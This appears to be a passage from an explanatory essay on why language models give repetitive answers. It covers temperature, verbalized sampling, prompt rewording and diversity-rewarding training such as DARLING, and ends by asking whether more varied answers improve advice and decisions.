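Ordinary business records can't easily fill the gap. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) point out that mistakes in screening ideas are invisible because nobody builds the rejected ones. A proper test would need a setting like Kickstarter, where projects go ahead whatever the model recommends. People would rate how unconventional each project is before anyone knew the results, and researchers would compare how often models rejected conventional and unconventional projects that turned out equally well.

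### People also avoid novelty

People are not a neutral standard for this comparison. De Freitas and colleagues describe research by Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, who found in 2012 that even people who say they value creativity tend to associate new ideas with impracticality and uncertainty. De Freitas and colleagues also review research suggesting that evaluators are less likely to choose highly novel ideas when they have many ideas to assess. Panels that work together for a long time can also develop shared, unstated views about what makes an idea promising, and a model trained on their past decisions would learn those views.

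The novelty benchmarks treat reviewers' opinions as the correct answers. If reviewers undervalue very unusual ideas, a model that agrees with them perfectly will too. The benchmarks therefore can't show whether models are more averse to novelty than people are.

AI advice may also make people more likely to reject ideas. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which an AI system recommended that evaluators pass or reject submissions. Evaluators were more likely to follow a recommendation when it came with a written reason. This effect was larger for rejections than for acceptances, and strongest in borderline cases. The reasons did not make evaluators better at telling when the AI was wrong, but recommendations without reasons led to better decisions than people made alone. A model with only a slight bias against unusual ideas could therefore lead people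 to reject many of them if it gives convincing reasons.

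## Can prompting or training widen the range of answers?

A model that never suggests an unusual option may not have learned any, or it may have learned several but give each almost no probability. Trying to widen its answers helps show which is the case. If a reworded request produces sensible alternatives, the model had already learned them, but if they appear only after further training, users can't fix the problem themselves.

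### Why a higher temperature adds nonsense first

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, but this works badly when one answer is much more likely than the others. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's most likely answer was sometimes more than a million times as likely as its second, a gap of about 14 nats (a gap of g nats means one answer is e^g times as likely as the other).

Suppose a model is writing a metaphor about time and has this gap between "river" and a sensible alternative, "thief". Its vocabulary also contains 50,000 tokens that would make no sense here, each with a probability of one in a hundred million.

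| Temperature | "River" | "Thief" | All nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.95% | 0.00008% | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 0.007% | 19% |
| 2 | 17% | 0.015% | 83% |

At temperature 1, "thief" is about 80 times as likely as any single nonsensical token, but there are so many nonsensical tokens that raising the temperature adds far more to their combined probability than to that of "thief". If every position in a reply were like this one, about 98% of twenty-token replies at a temperature of 1.5 would contain some nonsense, and hardly any would mention a thief. The software can exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, but even a cut-off at a thousandth of the most likely token's probability would exclude "thief" too.

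The gap in nats is divided by the temperature, so GPT-4o's highest setting, 2, halves it. That would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. Even the smallest gap in these tests, 3.75 nats, would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1.

In Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests, raising the temperature also made the models' answers more varied but soon produced gibberish, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. An earlier study of stories, *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), found only a weak link between temperature and novelty, while coherence fell as temperature rose. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that answers stayed similar at high temperatures. They attribute this partly to the markers that show an assistant where each speaker's turn begins, which narrow what it writes next.

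### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt and leaves the temperature alone. In the version that *Verbalized Sampling* recommends, a user asks for something, such as a short story about a bear, and an added instruction tells the model to write five responses and give each a probability. The instruction also tells the model to sample the responses either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response should have a probability below 10%. The software can then keep all five or pick one at random, either weighted by the stated probabilities or with equal chances. To collect thirty stories, it repeats the request six times.

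A model asked where to put spare savings might recommend an index fund every time. If asked instead for a distribution of answers, it might write "index fund, 60%", "savings account, 25%" and "pay off a loan, 15%". Drawing from that list would produce the loan advice about one time in seven. The model writes these percentages as text, and they are not the probabilities it uses when it answers directly.

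The method works because the likeliest reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the likeliest reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list. When Claude Sonnet 4 described how often it would name each American state, its percentages were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. When asked directly for a state, it kept naming California and Texas. Jang and colleagues had found that GPT-4o was better at describing public opinion than at acting it out. They compared their own descriptive prompt with verbalized sampling on 100 survey questions and found no significant difference in accuracy.

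In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced diversity scores 1.6 to 2.1 times those of direct requests. People also noticed the difference when they rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

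For jokes, a plain list produced over 90% of the improvement, so the probabilities added little. For stories, the list made almost no difference and the probabilities mattered much more.

The researchers also tested verbalized sampling on Tülu 3 70B, which let them compare the assistant with its base model. On poems, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After preference tuning, the score was 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling, two-thirds of the base model's score. Much of the variety that seemed lost in training could therefore be recovered by changing the prompt.

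Quality fell somewhat, especially in smaller models, and the researchers kept the lists short because long ones contained worse answers. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and asking them to reason first, or to add more answers over several turns, even improved their quality scores. The method also makes a person who wants one answer wait and pay for five.

Asking for probabilities may not be worthwhile when the aim is simply to collect many different answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared two prompts on simple questions, one that asked for all the answers and one that also asked for their probabilities. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain prompt and 87.2% when asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Coverage measures how many different answers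 appear, not how often each one does, so it doesn't test whether the probabilities are realistic.

### Rewording the request

Rewording a request can produce more varied answers even when it asks for only one. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about time" and eleven similar requests on 15 models, with 50 replies per model. One rewording told the model it was a poet known for "startling, unexpected imagery". Another told it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach.

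All five rewordings raised the diversity of the embeddings in most comparisons. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the replies vary in, from 17.4 to 28.9 within a typical model and from 43.7 to 120.2 when all the models' replies were pooled. Longer replies can't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

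The change in ideas was smaller. Among replies that an LLM judge could classify, the share giving the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The judge also could not classify 39–45% of the new replies, compared with 20% before. Those replies might contain new ideas or merely obscure writing, and nobody rated their quality.

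These results are part of a dispute about who can fix the problem. Jiang and colleagues concluded that solutions were needed "at the model training level", because a sampling method called min-p left most of the repetition in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampler is not evidence about prompts, and that Jiang and colleagues never tested a training method. They also argue that min-p was a poor choice, because it produced no more diversity than ordinary sampling in the human ratings its own developers collected. Companies could add a better prompt themselves, so users wouldn't have to do anything.

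This is a good argument against the claim that only retraining can help, but a weaker one for the claim that prompting is enough. The rewordings widened each model's range more clearly than they increased the differences between models, and by one of the three measures those differences did not increase at all. Wenger and Kenett found something similar with more general instructions. Models told to be imaginative had a variability score of 0.503, and models told to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" scored 0.492, both far below the human score.

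Varying the question from one call to the next also produces different answers. Jang and colleagues shuffled the options in opinion surveys, rephrased the questions and moved the description of the person GPT-4o was playing. The average distance between the model's answers and the real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. On a subset of 20 questions, these changes reduced the distance by 0.112, while raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced it by 0.015. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words had no effect. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the extra variety wasn't just noise.

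### Everyone's favourite unusual fruit

Asking for something unusual can replace one favourite with another. When Parikh asked 44 models to "name an unusual fruit", durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, and the top three fruits accounted for 84%. The request did widen the range. The models named 12 different fruits, compared with four when the same models were asked for any fruit, and durian was less dominant than apple, which made up 83% of the ordinary answers in the full census. But two answers drawn at random from the pool would still match at least 31% of the time, and someone who asked a second assistant for a more original suggestion would quite likely get "durian" again.

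GPT-4o did much the same with numbers. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

Verbalized sampling partly avoids this because the model has to write several different answers in one reply, so durian can be only one of them. Together, the two results suggest that models can produce many alternatives but rank them differently for each wording of the prompt, and that a single answer usually comes from the top of the ranking. A saver who asks for an "unconventional" investment may therefore get the most popular unconventional one.

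### Rewarding variety in training

Training could make variety the default. Preference tuning normally sharpens a model's distribution because it scores each answer separately, so a thousand copies of a good answer all earn the full reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, reduce the reward for repetition with a method called DARLING. The model writes several replies to the same request, and a classifier trained on human judgements decides which ones are equivalent. Each reply then earns

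$$R(y_i)=r(y_i)\times\frac{\text{number of other replies that differ from }y_i}{n-1}$$

where r is the quality score and n is the number of replies. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, each with a quality of 0.9, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three, so it earns 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The other two jokes earn the full 0.9, and training makes them more likely. An original but poor joke with a quality of 0.3 would earn only 0.3, so being different isn't enough.

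A simplified case shows how this changes the outcome of training. Suppose there are only two possible ideas, A and B, and the model gives A with probability p. Another reply will differ from A with probability 1 − p, so A's average reward is its quality times 1 − p, while B's is its quality times p. Without a KL penalty, training shifts probability towards the idea with the higher reward until the two are equal:

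$$q_A(1-p)=q_B\,p\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q_A}{q_A+q_B}$$

If answers A and B have qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, the model ends up giving A 53% of the time. Under ordinary preference tuning, the same difference of 0.1 could make A 148 times as likely as B. But if B's quality is 0.3 instead, the model still gives B 25% of the time, which would be a serious fault in financial or medical advice. In mathematics, wrong answers get no reward, so the model stops giving them.

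Li and colleagues trained two Llama assistants on 10,000 real chatbot queries. The win rates below come from an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4o. The last column shows the average number of replies that differed in meaning when the model answered the same request repeatedly.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 31.9% | 5.28 |
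| Llama 3.1 8B | quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none added | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING improved quality more than the quality reward alone did, perhaps because a model that tries more kinds of answer finds more good ones. The gain in distinct replies may be slightly overstated, because the classifiers used in training and testing learned from the same human labels. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged creative writing, the smaller model's biggest advantages over models of similar overall strength were in originality and avoiding clichés.

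In one example, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with reasons. The new answers are more varied and more specific, but nobody checked whether shoppers would be happier with them.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes training one model to respond to numbered "modes", so that changing the number produces a different kind of good answer. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use determinantal point processes, a mathematical tool that favours sets of dissimilar items. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) relies on synthetic examples. The diversity of Llama 3.1 8B's answers was still rising at 12,000 examples, and examples from general requests worked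 better than the same number from storytelling.

Sometimes the aim is to match how people's answers vary, not to get as much variety as possible. Skobelev and colleagues, who brought four assistants close to the human rate of matching answers by fine-tuning them on survey responses, also proved a limit on how far that rate can be off. If C is the chance that two answers to the same question match, p is the human distribution and q is the model's, then

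$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

If training brings the KL divergence down to 0.01, the model must give each answer about as often as people do, to within 10 percentage points. This suits a model that has to imitate survey respondents, but an adviser has no reason to recommend bad investments as often as people choose them.

Matching a base model's variety is also a doubtful goal, because some of that variety consists of useless answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only valid outputs and found that post-training increased the diversity of meaning in both programming and creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues found losses of diversity even among correct answers, but both findings can be true. For example, if a base model produces 10 valid answers in 100 attempts, all different, and the assistant trained from it produces 90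 valid answers with 30 different ideas, the assistant's valid answers are more repetitive but contain three times as many ideas.

No company is known to have used diversity-aware training in a deployed assistant. In October 2026, Parikh still described it as something that might reach production.

### Does more variety improve decisions?

A wider range of answers would improve advice if it also corrected the errors in a model's judgement. Jhang tested a method closely similar to verbalized sampling on probability estimates. Models gave either a single estimate or five estimates with weights that added up to one, and Jhang took the weighted average of the five. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's single estimate of the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry and belongs to a birdwatching club was 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.9%.

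Jhang preregistered 45 tests on biases such as anchoring and hindsight, and confirmed an effect in 11. Some of the tests compared giving one estimate with giving five. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was harmful. When the prompt stated that an event had happened and asked again how likely it was, gpt-oss-120b's answers were 10.7 percentage points further from 100% with five estimates than with one, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 4.2 points closer.

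The results for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number mentioned earlier, also differed between models. On a scale from 0 (ignoring an irrelevant number) to 1 (moving fully with it), asking for five estimates lowered Qwen3 8B's average from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. No test confirmed that the format changed the effect of a status quo label or a default, though neither had a confirmed effect to begin with.

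A follow-up traced the harm to the request for weights, which made the estimates themselves worse. Asking for weights as well as estimates increased three kinds of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Averaging the five estimates with those weights, instead of counting them equally, changed the errors by less than 0.1.

Averaging a model's five estimates may also remove little error, because the model writes them in one reply and each can depend on the ones before it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the five are worth only about 1.1 independent estimates.

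Variety has clearer benefits when answers can be checked. *Verbalized Sampling* had models write 1,000 mathematics problems and then trained other models on them. Average accuracy on three tests was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% after training on problems from direct requests and 36.1% after training on problems from verbalized sampling. DARLING also raised accuracy on competition mathematics, where software can reward a new method only if it leads to the right answer.

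A saver can't check advice this way. Picking one recommendation at random from a list would sometimes give the saver a worse option. Showing the whole list is more promising, because a saver with an expensive loan could notice that paying it off was one of the options. But people would still have to choose well, and a longer list may not change which option the model recommends. In the strategy experiments by Romasanta and colleagues, asking for pros and cons often barely changed the models' preferences. In most of the models Ross and Lo tested, web search made different clients' portfolios more alike. An experiment could give some savers one recommendation and others five, then compare how well their choices suited their debts, income and plans.
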